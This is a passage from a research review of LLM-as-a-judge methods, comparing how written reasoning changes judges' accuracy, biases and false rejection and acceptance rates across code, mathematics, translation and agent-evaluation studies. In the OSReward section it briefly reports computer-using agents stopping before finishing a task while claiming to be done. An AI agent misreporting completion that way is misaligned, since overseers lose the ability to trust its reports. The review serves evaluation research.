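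The two studies also report very different increases in computation. Zhang and colleagues found that the 4B model used 6.25 times as many tokens when it reasoned, while Jayarao and colleagues, in the earlier study, reported 1.82 times the computation. Much of the difference probably arises because Jayarao and colleagues included the computation for reading the prompt and the two answers, which is the same with or without reasoning and so makes the ratio smaller.

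### Cases where reasoning helped and where it hurt

Zhang and colleagues examined individual verdicts to find out why the gains varied so much. One JudgeBench problem required counting how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of these numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the count is 7 + 1 = 8. One of the two candidate answers missed the extra factor. The non-reasoning judge preferred that answer because its explanation was more detailed, while the reasoning judge calculated the count and found the mistake.

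In a second case, one candidate attributed the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. Both judges could easily recall the correct explanation, so the reasoning judge's extra text did not improve its accuracy.

In a third case, a medical question with many options, the reasoning judge picked the wrong candidate because it treated one detail, the right tuning fork for testing a patient's sense of vibration, as the main point of the question. Zhang and colleagues take this as an example of reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. The non-reasoning judge picked the right candidate, but partly because that answer was "more detailed", the same cue that had misled it in the mathematics problem. Some of the cases in which only the non-reasoning judge is right may therefore be luck.

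Judges that reason are still biased towards polished or long answers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, found that reasoning models were more accurate than non-reasoning ones, particularly on tasks that demand reasoning, and more robust to adversarial attacks. They still showed strong biases towards superficial quality, but having the judge write an evaluation plan first reduced these biases in both kinds of model. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models are still open to judging biases but resist them better when the content is factual. When Jayarao and colleagues had a model pad out the worse answer in each pair, the 4B judge's verdicts were 73.9% consistent without thinking and 83.5% consistent with it, so padding still affected about one verdict in six.

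### Scoring on a scale

Written reasoning can make a judge less accurate when it scores answers one at a time. Wang and colleagues compared judging with and without a brief written explanation, using GPT-4o and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging. The judges scored answers from 1 to 9, with either one or two answers per prompt. Each score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. An item counted as correct if the better answer got the higher score. Judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases.

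These 40 cases come from testing four models in two scoring formats on five datasets, so they are not independent experiments. The small models account for 24 of the 30 cases in which judges did better without the explanation. GPT-4o did better without it in 6 of its 10 cases, mostly by a point or less.

The same judges also chose directly between two answers, and in this task the effect reversed for the small models. The table shows accuracy on all of RewardBench, first with the explanation and then without it.

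| Judge | Scoring answers singly | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 → 88.0 | 88.6 → 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 → 79.3 | 74.2 → 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 → 72.1 | 63.9 → 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 → 75.2 | 69.7 → 48.8 |

For Llama, the contrast was sharpest on mathematics and code, where removing the explanation raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 81.9% when it scored answers singly but lowered it from 78.3% to 64.6% when it chose between two. Wang and colleagues suggest that choosing is harder because the judge has to take in two answers at once, so a small model gains more from writing out the comparison than it loses in other ways.

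### How reasoning sharpens the score

The loss comes from what Wang and colleagues call sharpening, which is easiest to see by following a judge until it writes its score.

1. The judge reads the question and a candidate answer. Just before it writes the score, it assigns a probability to each number from 1 to 9.
2. A direct judge that is unsure spreads its probability over several numbers. The mean of this distribution can express a slight preference, such as 7.15 for one answer and 6.70 for another.
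3. A judge that reasons first commits itself to one explanation, although it could have written many others. The score then has to fit that explanation, so nearly all the probability goes to one number.
4. If the explanations for two answers come out alike, both answers get the same score. The slight preference is gone.

In this invented example, answer A is a little better than answer B.

| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Most likely score | Mean |
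|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | 20% | 45% | 35% | 7 | 7.15 |
| B, direct | 40% | 50% | 10% | 7 | 6.70 |
| A, after reasoning | 2% | 96% | 2% | 7 | 7.00 |
| B, after reasoning | 2% | 96% | 2% | 7 | 7.00 |

Probability theory gives a compact description of what has gone missing. If s is the score, x the question and answer, and e an explanation, then a reasoning judge's overall chance of giving each score is

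P(s | x) = Σ P(e | x) × P(s | x, e),

summed over all the explanations it might write. The total variance of the score is the average variance within an explanation plus the variance between explanations. A single run reveals only the first part. Running the judge many times and averaging the scores would recover the second part at a much higher price, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

When the judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time, their score distributions were narrower with an explanation than without one. The standard deviation fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale for GPT-4o, and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama.

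The spread of probability across scores can help identify the better answer. When GPT-4o gave no explanation, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean score favoured the right answer in 72% of these ties. Since a tie earned half a point, breaking ties with the mean added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points. This is nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the most likely score (84.0%) and the mean (88.0%). For Llama, 35% of pairs were tied and the mean favoured the right answer in 69% of them, which accounts for 6.7 of a 7.1-point difference.

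The harm therefore depends on how the evaluator obtains the score. An evaluator who takes only the number the judge writes discards the spread of probability across scores, even when the judge gives no explanation. When the four models scored RewardBench answers singly, removing the explanation gained an average of only 1.4 points with the written number, compared with 6.5 points with the mean. Using the mean requires access to the model's probabilities, which a user who sees only text doesn't have.

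Sharpening is appropriate when the explanation correctly finds, for example, an arithmetic mistake in answer B. The judge should then become more certain, and B's score should fall. Sharpening does damage when a short, generic explanation makes the judge certain without adding information. Wang and colleagues used one prompt for each format and no models trained to reason at length, so their result is compatible with the large gains for Qwen3, which came from longer reasoning and from choosing between answers.

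### Translations and summaries

Training models to reason at length doesn't reliably improve their scoring either. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita et al., 2025) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones as judges of translations and news summaries, measuring how closely their scores correlated with human scores. For translations, the judges listed the errors and their severity before giving a score, so even the non-reasoning judges did some written analysis.

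DeepSeek-R1 was a less accurate judge than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. On translation, R1's correlation with human scores was 0.364 against V3's 0.490 for English-to-German and 0.441 against 0.512 for Chinese-to-English, though the two were level for Hebrew-to-English. On summaries, R1's correlation averaged 0.351 over four qualities, against 0.399 for V3. Three smaller models trained on R1's output also did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts on every language pair and on the summary average.

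OpenAI's o3-mini behaved differently. On English-to-German translation, its correlation rose with reasoning effort, from 0.471 at low effort to 0.517 at medium and 0.577 at high. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.410. On summaries, the effort setting made almost no difference (0.333 to 0.337), and GPT-4o-mini was slightly ahead at 0.346. Comparing effort levels isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing the two models, because Larionov and colleagues only presume that GPT-4o-mini is the nearest non-reasoning equivalent. OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

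Reasoning models are not always better at judging a summary's consistency, meaning whether the article supports what the summary states. R1 reached 0.565 on consistency and V3 only 0.331, but o3-mini reached about 0.24, against 0.430 for GPT-4o-mini. The advantage therefore depends on the model and not on reasoning as such. R1's result alone would have made consistency an exception among the qualities of summaries, and would have fit the pattern from mathematics, since a judge can check consistency claim by claim.

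When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it tended to give lower scores. On translation, the correlation between the number of reasoning tokens and the score was −0.346 at low effort, −0.414 at medium and −0.474 at high. On summaries it was weaker, between −0.149 and −0.209, and for R1 it was close to zero on both tasks. These correlations don't show that reasoning makes a judge more severe, because they run across different texts. A bad translation contains more errors to discuss, so it would get both a longer analysis and a lower score even if reasoning had no effect on severity. Comparing the average scores for the same texts at different effort levels would test for such an effect.

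Longer reasoning was only slightly more accurate. At high effort, the correlation between reasoning length and the size of o3-mini's error on translation was −0.118, so length accounts for just over 1% of the variation in error.

### Grading mathematics

*Rethinking LLM Judges* (ICLR 2026) tested judges on two sets of competition mathematics problems with human grades, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Letting the judge reason freely often made its grades less consistent and did not significantly change its performance, even though reasoning should help a grader follow the steps of a solution. Reasoning in a prescribed structure restored agreement with human graders and often worked better than scoring without a reasoning prompt.

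Structure helped most with models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. These models reason at length regardless of the prompt, so the experiment compared ways of organising their reasoning but did not test them without it. The best method overall was to have the judge compare the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. It ranked among the top three methods on all five models and first on three. More elaborate procedures, such as a debate between judges, did worse.

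Reasoning does not necessarily make a judge more accurate when a task requires calculation. In the RewardBench comparisons, the judge has to find out which of two solutions is wrong, and a single arithmetic error can be enough to identify it. In competition grading, the judge also has to decide how much credit a partly correct proof deserves. A judge that reasons freely may find the gap in a proof but still give a different number of marks for it on each run, while a fixed structure leaves less room for this variation. *Rethinking LLM Judges* does not isolate this mechanism, but the mechanism would explain why consistency fell most when the judge reasoned without constraints.

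Reasoning may help weaker judges more, but there is less evidence for this than for the effect of the task. Zhang and colleagues found that the room for improvement shrinks as models grow, but the gains quoted above were 8.3, 4.5 and 5.7 points from the smallest model to the largest, which is not a steady decline. The three models that Jayarao and colleagues tested gained about the same on average. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the small models gained most from an explanation when choosing and lost most when scoring. Most of these judges have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the larger ones date from 2024 and early 2025, so it is unknown how large the effect is for the strongest current models.

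### Using reasoning only where it helps

If reasoning helps with some items and wastes money on others, an evaluator can try to choose the mode for each item. The counts from Jayarao and colleagues suggest that a perfect choice would use thinking for only 2.7% of ordinary chat items and 16.6% of reasoning items. It would also be 1.7 to 4.0 points more accurate than always thinking, depending on the category, because the judge gets some items right only without thinking. Some of those items are random flips that no method could predict.

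Zhang and colleagues asked the non-reasoning judge whether it needed to reason about each comparison, yes or no. It answered yes at least 99.5% of the time at every model size, so this method used about as much compute as reasoning about every comparison.

Their own method, RACER, learns the choice from data. They first ran both modes on training comparisons and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. A small neural network then learned to look at the question and the two answers and decide which mode to use. With r for a correct verdict, c for the cost and C for the budget, the basic aim is to

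maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ C.

During training, a penalty on cost rises when the network overspends and falls towards zero when it has money to spare.

Such a network may fail on questions unlike those in its training data. RACER therefore trains for the worst case among distributions close to the training data, by giving more weight to examples with below-average results. For accuracy, example i gets a weight proportional to exp((r̄ − rᵢ)/τ), where rᵢ is its result and r̄ is the average. For cost, the sign is reversed so that expensive examples get more weight. A smaller τ makes the training more cautious by shifting more weight to these examples.

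In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 67.3% of the time. A version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason was right 79.9% of the time, at 4.1 times the cost. RACER, a router that chooses between the two, reached 80.4% at 2.5 times the cost. Choosing at random reached 75.0% at a slightly higher cost than RACER's. On the Qwen3 models, RACER beat the best competing router by about 0.6 to 1.1 points, so most of the benefit comes from using a router, not from RACER's particular method. The tests on standard benchmarks also switched off RACER's extra weighting for cost, so they provide little evidence about that half of the method.

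*Mixture of Graders* compared 13 grading strategies on competition mathematics and found that, in hindsight, the best strategy for a problem differed from the best fixed strategy in 76% of cases. This figure probably overstates how much a router could gain by choosing a strategy for each problem. If all 13 strategies were equally good but noisy, the one that did best on a given problem would still usually differ from the fixed strategy by chance.

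Routing could also make grading inconsistent when judges score single answers, a risk that pairwise tests can't detect. If the reasoning and direct modes differ in leniency, the questions sent to the reasoning judge would be held to a different standard from the rest.

### Which experiments could have detected a change in leniency

The pairwise experiments, in which judges chose between two answers, could not have detected a change in leniency. These were the studies by Jayarao and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, and part of the study by Wang and colleagues.

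Correlation with human scores also doesn't detect a uniform change in severity. If a judge took one point off every score, its correlation with the human graders would stay the same. The main results of Larionov and colleagues and the correlations in *Rethinking LLM Judges* therefore can't show whether reasoning lowered the grades. Larionov and colleagues also measured the absolute gap between the judge's score and the human one, which is sensitive to a shift in severity but doesn't show its direction.

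Two of the experiments produced data that could show how reasoning affects leniency. Larionov and colleagues had o3-mini score the same texts at three levels of effort, so the average signed difference from the human scores would show whether more reasoning made the judge harsher. Wang and colleagues had four models score the same answers one at a time, with and without an explanation, but used the scores only to rank the answers in each pair. Applying a pass mark to the scores on the mathematics and code items, where the worse answer is generally wrong, would give a false rejection rate and a false acceptance rate for each condition.

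## Whether reasoning makes judges stricter

Some judges reject far more correct answers when the prompt requires more work. But the experiments with the largest increases changed more than the amount of reasoning. In the best-known ones, the judge also had to fix whatever it rejected. When experimenters changed only the reasoning effort, average leniency barely changed. Many judges that reason before giving a verdict are still too lenient.

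### Judging code against a written requirement

The main evidence that reasoning makes judges stricter comes from two studies of code review by Jin and Chen. In the 2025 study, they gave three models correct Python programs and asked whether each met its written requirement. In the 2026 study, they used five models and paired every correct program with a faulty version, so they could measure how often the models rejected correct programs and how often they accepted faulty ones.

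The programs came from three benchmarks with over 700 tasks in total. HumanEval and MBPP contain programming problems described in words, and QuixBugs is a small set of algorithms with known defects. The judges could not run any tests. One of the three prompts asked for only a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a verdict, an explanation and a repaired program.

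The table gives the 2026 results on the two larger benchmarks. Each cell shows the false rejection rate followed by the false acceptance rate, in per cent.

| Judge and benchmark | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9 / 3.7 | 74.1 / 0.0 | 87.9 / near 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
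| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 58.5 / 6.6 | 55.7 / 6.9 | 62.3 / 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 34.7 / 10.3 | 35.1 / 11.1 | 39.6 / 7.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, HumanEval | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, MBPP | 60.9 / 5.3 | 47.8 / 7.1 | 74.3 / 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
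| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 74.7 / 3.6 | 91.9 / 0.4 | 88.2 / 1.9 |

Compared with the shortest prompt, the longest raised every model's false rejection rate on every benchmark, including QuixBugs, by 4 to 52 percentage points. False acceptances fell in nearly every case, but most judges had made few to begin with. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 fewer faulty programs but rejected 267 more correct ones. Its accuracy fell from about 80% to 56% on a test set with equal numbers of faulty and correct programs.

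In signal detection terms, most of this change is a shift in the criterion (c). On HumanEval, c rose for all five models between the shortest prompt and the longest, from 0.6 to 1.0 for Claude and from 0.6 to 1.7 for GPT-4o. Discrimination (d') changed little for Claude (2.6 to 2.7), Gemini (2.0 both times) and Mistral (1.8 to 1.7), but fell from 2.6 to 2.1 for GPT-4o and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama. GPT-4o's d' of 2.1 is imprecise because the model made no false acceptances under the longest prompt, so the value depends on the correction for extreme rates.

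The labels could partly explain why the rates are so high overall. The benchmarks' own solutions count as correct, even though a judge may have a fair reason to reject one if the requirement is vague. Claude's false rejection rate with the shortest prompt was more than twice as high on MBPP as on HumanEval, which suggests that the benchmark matters a good deal. But vague requirements can't explain the increase from one prompt to the next, since the programs stayed the same.

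### The explanation or the repair

In all three prompts, the verdict comes before any explanation or repair, so only the request to explain or repair could change it. Comparing the prompts in pairs helps show which request had more effect.

Adding only the explanation had no consistent effect. Across the five models and three benchmarks, false rejections rose in eight cases, fell in six and stayed the same in one. GPT-4o and Llama became much stricter on all three benchmarks. Mistral became more lenient on all three, and on HumanEval its false acceptance rate more than doubled.

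Asking for a repair as well as an explanation raised false rejections in 12 of the 15 cases. The three exceptions all involved Llama, which already rejected at least 86% of correct programs when asked only for an explanation. Asking for a repair therefore raised false rejections more consistently than asking for an explanation did, although for GPT-4o the explanation alone had the larger effect on the two bigger benchmarks.

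The 2025 study also tested two prompts that put the analysis before the verdict and don't ask for a repair. In one, the judge lists what the program must do to meet the requirement, checks each item, and then decides. In the other, it describes what the program should do and what it actually does, then compares the two. The table shows false rejection rates in per cent.

| Judge and benchmark | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and repair | List of obligations, then verdict | Comparison of behaviour, then verdict |
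|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 47.6 | 89.0 | 28.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 36.3 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o, QuixBugs | 37.5 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 40.9 | 47.0 | 32.3 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 33.5 | 38.5 | 30.9 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, QuixBugs | 27.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 22.0 | 33.0 | 17.1 | 22.0 |
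| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 43.1 | 44.7 | 33.9 | 37.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QuixBugs | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 17.5 |

The two analysis-first prompts lowered the false rejection rate in 14 of 18 comparisons with the shortest prompt, raised it in three, and left it unchanged in one. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, and these were the only prompts in the two studies that made the judge reason before its verdict.

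The 2025 study used only correct programs, so a judge that approved everything would have scored perfectly, and the two prompts may only have made the judges more lenient. Under the first prompt, the judge had to decide whether the program met all the "essential" obligations, and that wording could itself make judges more lenient. Jin and Chen also wrote both prompts to reduce false rejections, after seeing how common these were.

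In the 2025 study, only GPT-4o became much stricter under the repair prompt. Its false rejection rate rose by 32 to 42 points across the three benchmarks, while Gemini's rose by at most 6 points and Claude's by at most 11. Jin and Chen summarize the effect as a loss of roughly 20 to 40 points, but that describes only GPT-4o.

The smaller effects may be no larger than the variation between runs. The 2026 study reports results for the longest prompt twice, the second time as the baseline for a proposed remedy. On HumanEval, Gemini's false rejection rate was 34.1% the first time and 25.0% the second, while Claude's rose from 36.0% to 46.0%. Gemini's second rate was slightly below its rate with the shortest prompt, and its second rates on MBPP and QuixBugs were also lower than with the shortest prompt. GPT-4o's and Llama's large increases appear in both sets of results, but Gemini's increase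 does not.

Jin and Chen also looked at the reasons judges gave for rejecting correct programs. Of 4,190 such explanations, 48% were based on a supposed error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% on a supposed boundary error, such as "less than" instead of "at most", and 12% on a misreading of the task's requirements. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

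Judges often rejected a faulty program without correctly identifying the type of bug. When they correctly rejected HumanEval programs under the longest prompt, their explanations gave the right type of bug in 44% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The explanations gave the right symptom, such as a wrong result, in at least 96% of cases. A judge can describe such a general symptom without finding the bug, so a low false acceptance rate may be partly due to suspicion of programs in general.

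The judges gave their verdict before their explanation, and some explanations contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o, which also checked the replies for contradictions, found 61 in its own. In 93% of these, the verdict was no, but the explanation described a program that met the requirement. GPT-4o found 147 contradictions in Gemini's replies, and in 88% of these the verdict was yes, but the explanation pointed out faults. Reasoning before the verdict might therefore have made GPT-4o more lenient and Gemini stricter.

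### Longer prompts and disputed answers

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* tested 60 judge designs, combining each of ten reasoning models with each of three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Every design graded the same 600 answers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions on many subjects. The judges saw a reference answer for each question. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%.

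The study measures leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. This leniency rate was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Multiplying this rate by the number of errors gives the false-acceptance counts in the table.

| Setting | Verdicts | Errors | Leniency rate | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest prompt | 12,000 | 406 | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
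| Middle prompt | 12,000 | 386 | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Longest prompt | 12,000 | 475 | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |
| Low effort | 18,000 | 644 | 66.9% | 431 | 213 |
| Medium effort | 18,000 | 623 | 69.2% | 431 | 192 |

Judges made about a quarter fewer false acceptances with the longest prompt than with the shortest, but three times as many false rejections. For some models, false rejections rose without any drop in false acceptances. DeepSeek V4 Pro's false rejections rose from 4 to 54, and its false acceptances rose from 19 to 22. GPT-5.6 Terra's false rejections rose from 9 to 56, and it made 22 false acceptances with both prompts. In contrast, gpt-oss 120b's false acceptances fell from 16 to 4, while its false rejections rose from 9 to 25.

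The longest prompt tells the judge to reason carefully, but it also sets a stricter standard. The judge must check the working even when the answer matches the reference, and must reject the whole response for one critical error or one missing part. Under these rules, which the shortest prompt lacks, a response with the right final answer and a flawed derivation should fail. The change in leniency is therefore good evidence that detailed instructions matter, but weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

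The study's labeling method also inflates the number of false rejections. All 60 designs agreed on 429 answers. On another 124, at least 90% of the designs agreed, and the majority verdict became the label. If a few strict designs rejected an answer that the majority accepted, their verdicts therefore counted as false rejections, even if they had found a real flaw. The researchers labeled the remaining 47 answers by hand.

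Of the 150 extra false rejections under the longest prompt, 125 were of answers labelled by a 90% majority. On the disputed answers, which people had labelled, the longest prompt made judges somewhat stricter and somewhat more accurate. False rejections rose only from 62 to 87, while false acceptances fell from 297 to 229. The leniency rate fell from 82.7% to 72.5%, and accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.3%.

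The choice of model affected leniency more than the prompt did. Across all designs, the leniency rate ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which made 208 false acceptances and only 6 false rejections. Gemini 3.7 Flash was grading answers from another Google model, which the study suggests may have made it more lenient. On the answers labelled by a 90% majority, the leniency rate was 0% for three models and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but some of these rates are based on very few errors. GPT-5.5, for example, made only five, all of them false rejections.

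The leniency rate is the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances, so it doesn't measure how many errors the judge makes. Over all 600 answers, gpt-oss 120b and GPT-5.6 Terra have similar leniency rates (43.2% and 41.1%), but gpt-oss made 32 false acceptances and 42 false rejections, and Terra made about twice as many of each. The rate also depends on the share of answers that are wrong, because more wrong answers give a judge more chances to accept one. It resembles the P+ of Thakur and colleagues, but it is calculated from error counts instead of error rates.

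### Changing only the reasoning effort

The same study found that reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency. Judges made 431 false acceptances at each level of effort. At medium effort they made 192 false rejections, 21 fewer than at low effort. That difference is about 0.1% of all verdicts and, if anything, it suggests that more reasoning makes judges less strict.

Individual models shifted more, in both directions. With more reasoning effort, Qwen 3.8 27B became more lenient; its false rejections fell from 28 to 11 and its false acceptances rose from 28 to 38. DeepSeek V4 Pro became stricter, with false rejections rising from 29 to 43 and false acceptances falling from 30 to 27. These counts are small, and some might also have changed in a second run at the same effort. Two designs that differed only in effort gave different verdicts on 2.0% of all answers and on 13.5% of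 the disputed ones.

Two features of the experiment limit how far this result generalizes. All the judges reasoned at both levels, so the experiment doesn't compare reasoning with giving a verdict directly. The task was also easy for them, since they had a reference answer and agreed unanimously on more than 70% of the items. Reasoning could have a larger effect when a judge has to work out for itself whether an answer is right.

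*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides a second test of reasoning effort, using judges that score against written criteria instead of a simple reference answer. It compares judges on nine sets of human-graded material, including learners' essays, dialogue and chemistry answers. The main judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Seven of the nine sets used graded levels, so leniency on those sets is the average difference between the judge's level and the human one.

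On six of these seven sets, all three judges rated the material lower on average than the human raters did. The same was true of six sets when the judges ran at high reasoning effort. These averages don't measure false rejection rates. The count of sets also shows only whether the judges rated lower than humans, not by how much, so they may have become somewhat harsher or milder at high effort. None of the three ran with reasoning off.

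The study's other judges suggest that a judge can be harsh without reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One, Jev, placed the material below the human level on the same six sets as the reasoning judges did. The other, Perplexity's Decider, placed it below the human level on only four of the seven sets when it chose between the levels directly.

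The gap was widest for the learners' essays. Human raters gave one of the two top levels in 36.3% of cases, but Jev and the three reasoning judges did so in no more than 4.2%. The reasoning judges matched the human level exactly in 14% to 30% of cases. When the Decider's expected level was taken as its answer, it matched in 51.0%, about as often as a human rater matched the other raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. The Decider differs from the other judges in its training as well as in writing no reasoning, so its closer agreement with the raters doesn't show that reasoning caused the low scores.

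*OSReward* tested the effect of longer reasoning on judges of computer-using agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a desktop, phone or browser. The judge reads the agent's actions and stated thoughts, looks at the last few screenshots, and decides whether the agent completed the task. A stronger thinking setting raised accuracy by a few points for the weakest judge tested and made almost no difference for the strongest. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort in steps also produced small gains.

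Thinking seems to have made one very lenient judge catch more failed runs. Qwen3-VL-8B, the weakest model that *OSReward* ran at two thinking settings, falsely rejected only 0.2% of successful runs in the main test. It had almost no false rejections to remove, so its accuracy gain of a few points must have come from accepting fewer failed runs. The gain doesn't show whether thinking also made the judge reject more successful runs.

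The gains for strong judges are also small compared with random variation. Between 6% and 9% of verdicts changed when *OSReward* reran the same judges on the same material at a temperature of 0.7. Most of these changes cancel out in an average, but they make it hard to attribute a small shift to thinking when each setting has only one run.

### Judges that reason and still accept too much

The main results of *OSReward* show that reasoning does not reliably remove leniency. *OSReward* prompted all 27 judges to write a brief thought before their verdict, so none gave a direct verdict. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agent had failed in 57% of the runs.

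*OSReward* plots how often each judge recognises successes against how often it catches failures, so a judge on the diagonal is equally good at both. The table gives some of these judges' positions as percentage error rates. The hard set has 284 runs, mostly chosen from those on which the human labellers had disagreed.

| Judge | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate, hard set | False acceptance rate, hard set |
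|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.2 | 53.7 | 1.2 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 31.0 | 9.3 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.5 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 33.7 | 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 30.2 | 30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 52.3 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 7.8 | 69.8 | 22.7 |

Most of the 27 judges erred toward leniency, as did the best small judges of mathematics in *SLMJury*. False acceptances outnumbered false rejections three to one across all judges, and about two to one among the strongest. The most common error was accepting a run in which the agent had stopped before finishing the task, often after saying it was done. This error made up two-thirds of all mistakes and at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. False rejections happened when the agent reached its goal by an unexpected route, made detours, or left no clear sign of success on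 the screen.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on strictness. GPT-4o and the Qwen3-VL models, which are not trained to reason at length by default, are among the most lenient, but they are also weaker or older than the strictest models. Models from the same developer can also differ greatly. GPT-5.2 falsely rejected more than three times as many successful runs as GPT-5.5 did.

*OSReward* also trained two judges, and the results show that a judge's leniency can change even if it always reasons first. The first stage of training taught a model to imitate the written reasoning and verdicts of stronger judges. The second used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, most of them failures that looked like successes. In both stages the judge wrote a thought before its verdict. After the second stage, its overall ability to tell successes from failures was nearly unchanged,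 but it caught more failures and accepted fewer successes. A reasoning judge's strictness may therefore depend as much on its training examples as on whether it reasons.

### The change in each error rate

The table lists the experiments that bear on leniency, including the early mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues. Only the first two rows and the two rows on the 60 judge designs let readers compare both kinds of error. None of those four rows compares a direct verdict with one given after written reasoning.

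| Study | What changed | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, 2026 | Explanation added after the verdict | From 13 points lower to 38 points higher; up in 8 of 15 cases | From 23 points lower to 8 points higher |
| Jin and Chen, 2026 | Explanation and repair added after the verdict | 4 to 52 points higher; up in all 15 cases | Lower in nearly every case |
| Jin and Chen, 2025 | Analysis added before the verdict, no repair | From 33 points lower to 15 points higher; down in 14 of 18 cases | Not measured |
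| *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* | Longest prompt instead of shortest, with stricter rules | 76 → 226 of 12,000 verdicts | 330 → 249 of 12,000 verdicts |
| *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* | Medium effort instead of low | 213 → 192 of 18,000 verdicts | 431 → 431 of 18,000 verdicts |
| *OSReward* | Stronger thinking setting | Unclear from the accuracy gain | Lower for the weakest judge, by inference; otherwise unclear |
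| Rao and Callison-Burch | High effort instead of the default | No rate for graded levels; scores below human ones on 6 of 7 sets at both settings | No rate for graded levels |
| Zheng and colleagues | Judge solves the problem first | Not measured | 14 → 6 of 20 cases |

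## Why reasoning might move a judge's bar

Several mechanisms could change a judge's leniency when it reasons, though not all in the same direction. Some don't need written reasoning, because the wording of the prompt could be enough. The table gives the change each mechanism predicts, compared with a direct verdict from the same judge.

| Mechanism | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
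| Each added check can wrongly fault the answer | Rise | Fall |
| The prompt implies that the answer has a defect | Rise | Fall |
| The judge solves the problem first and compares | Rise on questions it can't solve | Fall, unless the judge makes the candidate's mistake |
| Each run follows one of many possible arguments | Rise | Rise or fall, depending on the judge's usual verdict |
| The judge follows the candidate's argument | Fall | Rise |
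| The judge looks for support for the final answer | Fall | Rise |

Some mechanisms predict the same changes, so the two error rates can't identify the cause on their own.

### Accumulating checks

A judge that reasons may check the units, the definitions, each step and each requirement. If it rejects an answer for a single fault, every check is another chance to reject a correct answer.

In an invented example, a judge rejects an answer if any check faults it, and each check wrongly faults a correct answer 3% of the time, independently of the others. A judge that makes n checks then accepts a correct answer with probability 0.97ⁿ, which is 97% for one check and 74% for ten. For wrong answers, the example assumes that only the first check targets the flaw and catches it 60% of the time. The other nine checks fault a wrong answer only by accident, also 3% of the time, so a judge that makes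 ten checks rejects 1 − 0.40 × 0.97⁹, or 70%, of wrong answers.

| | One check | Ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 97% | 74% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 60% | 70% |
| Discrimination (d') | 2.1 | 1.1 |
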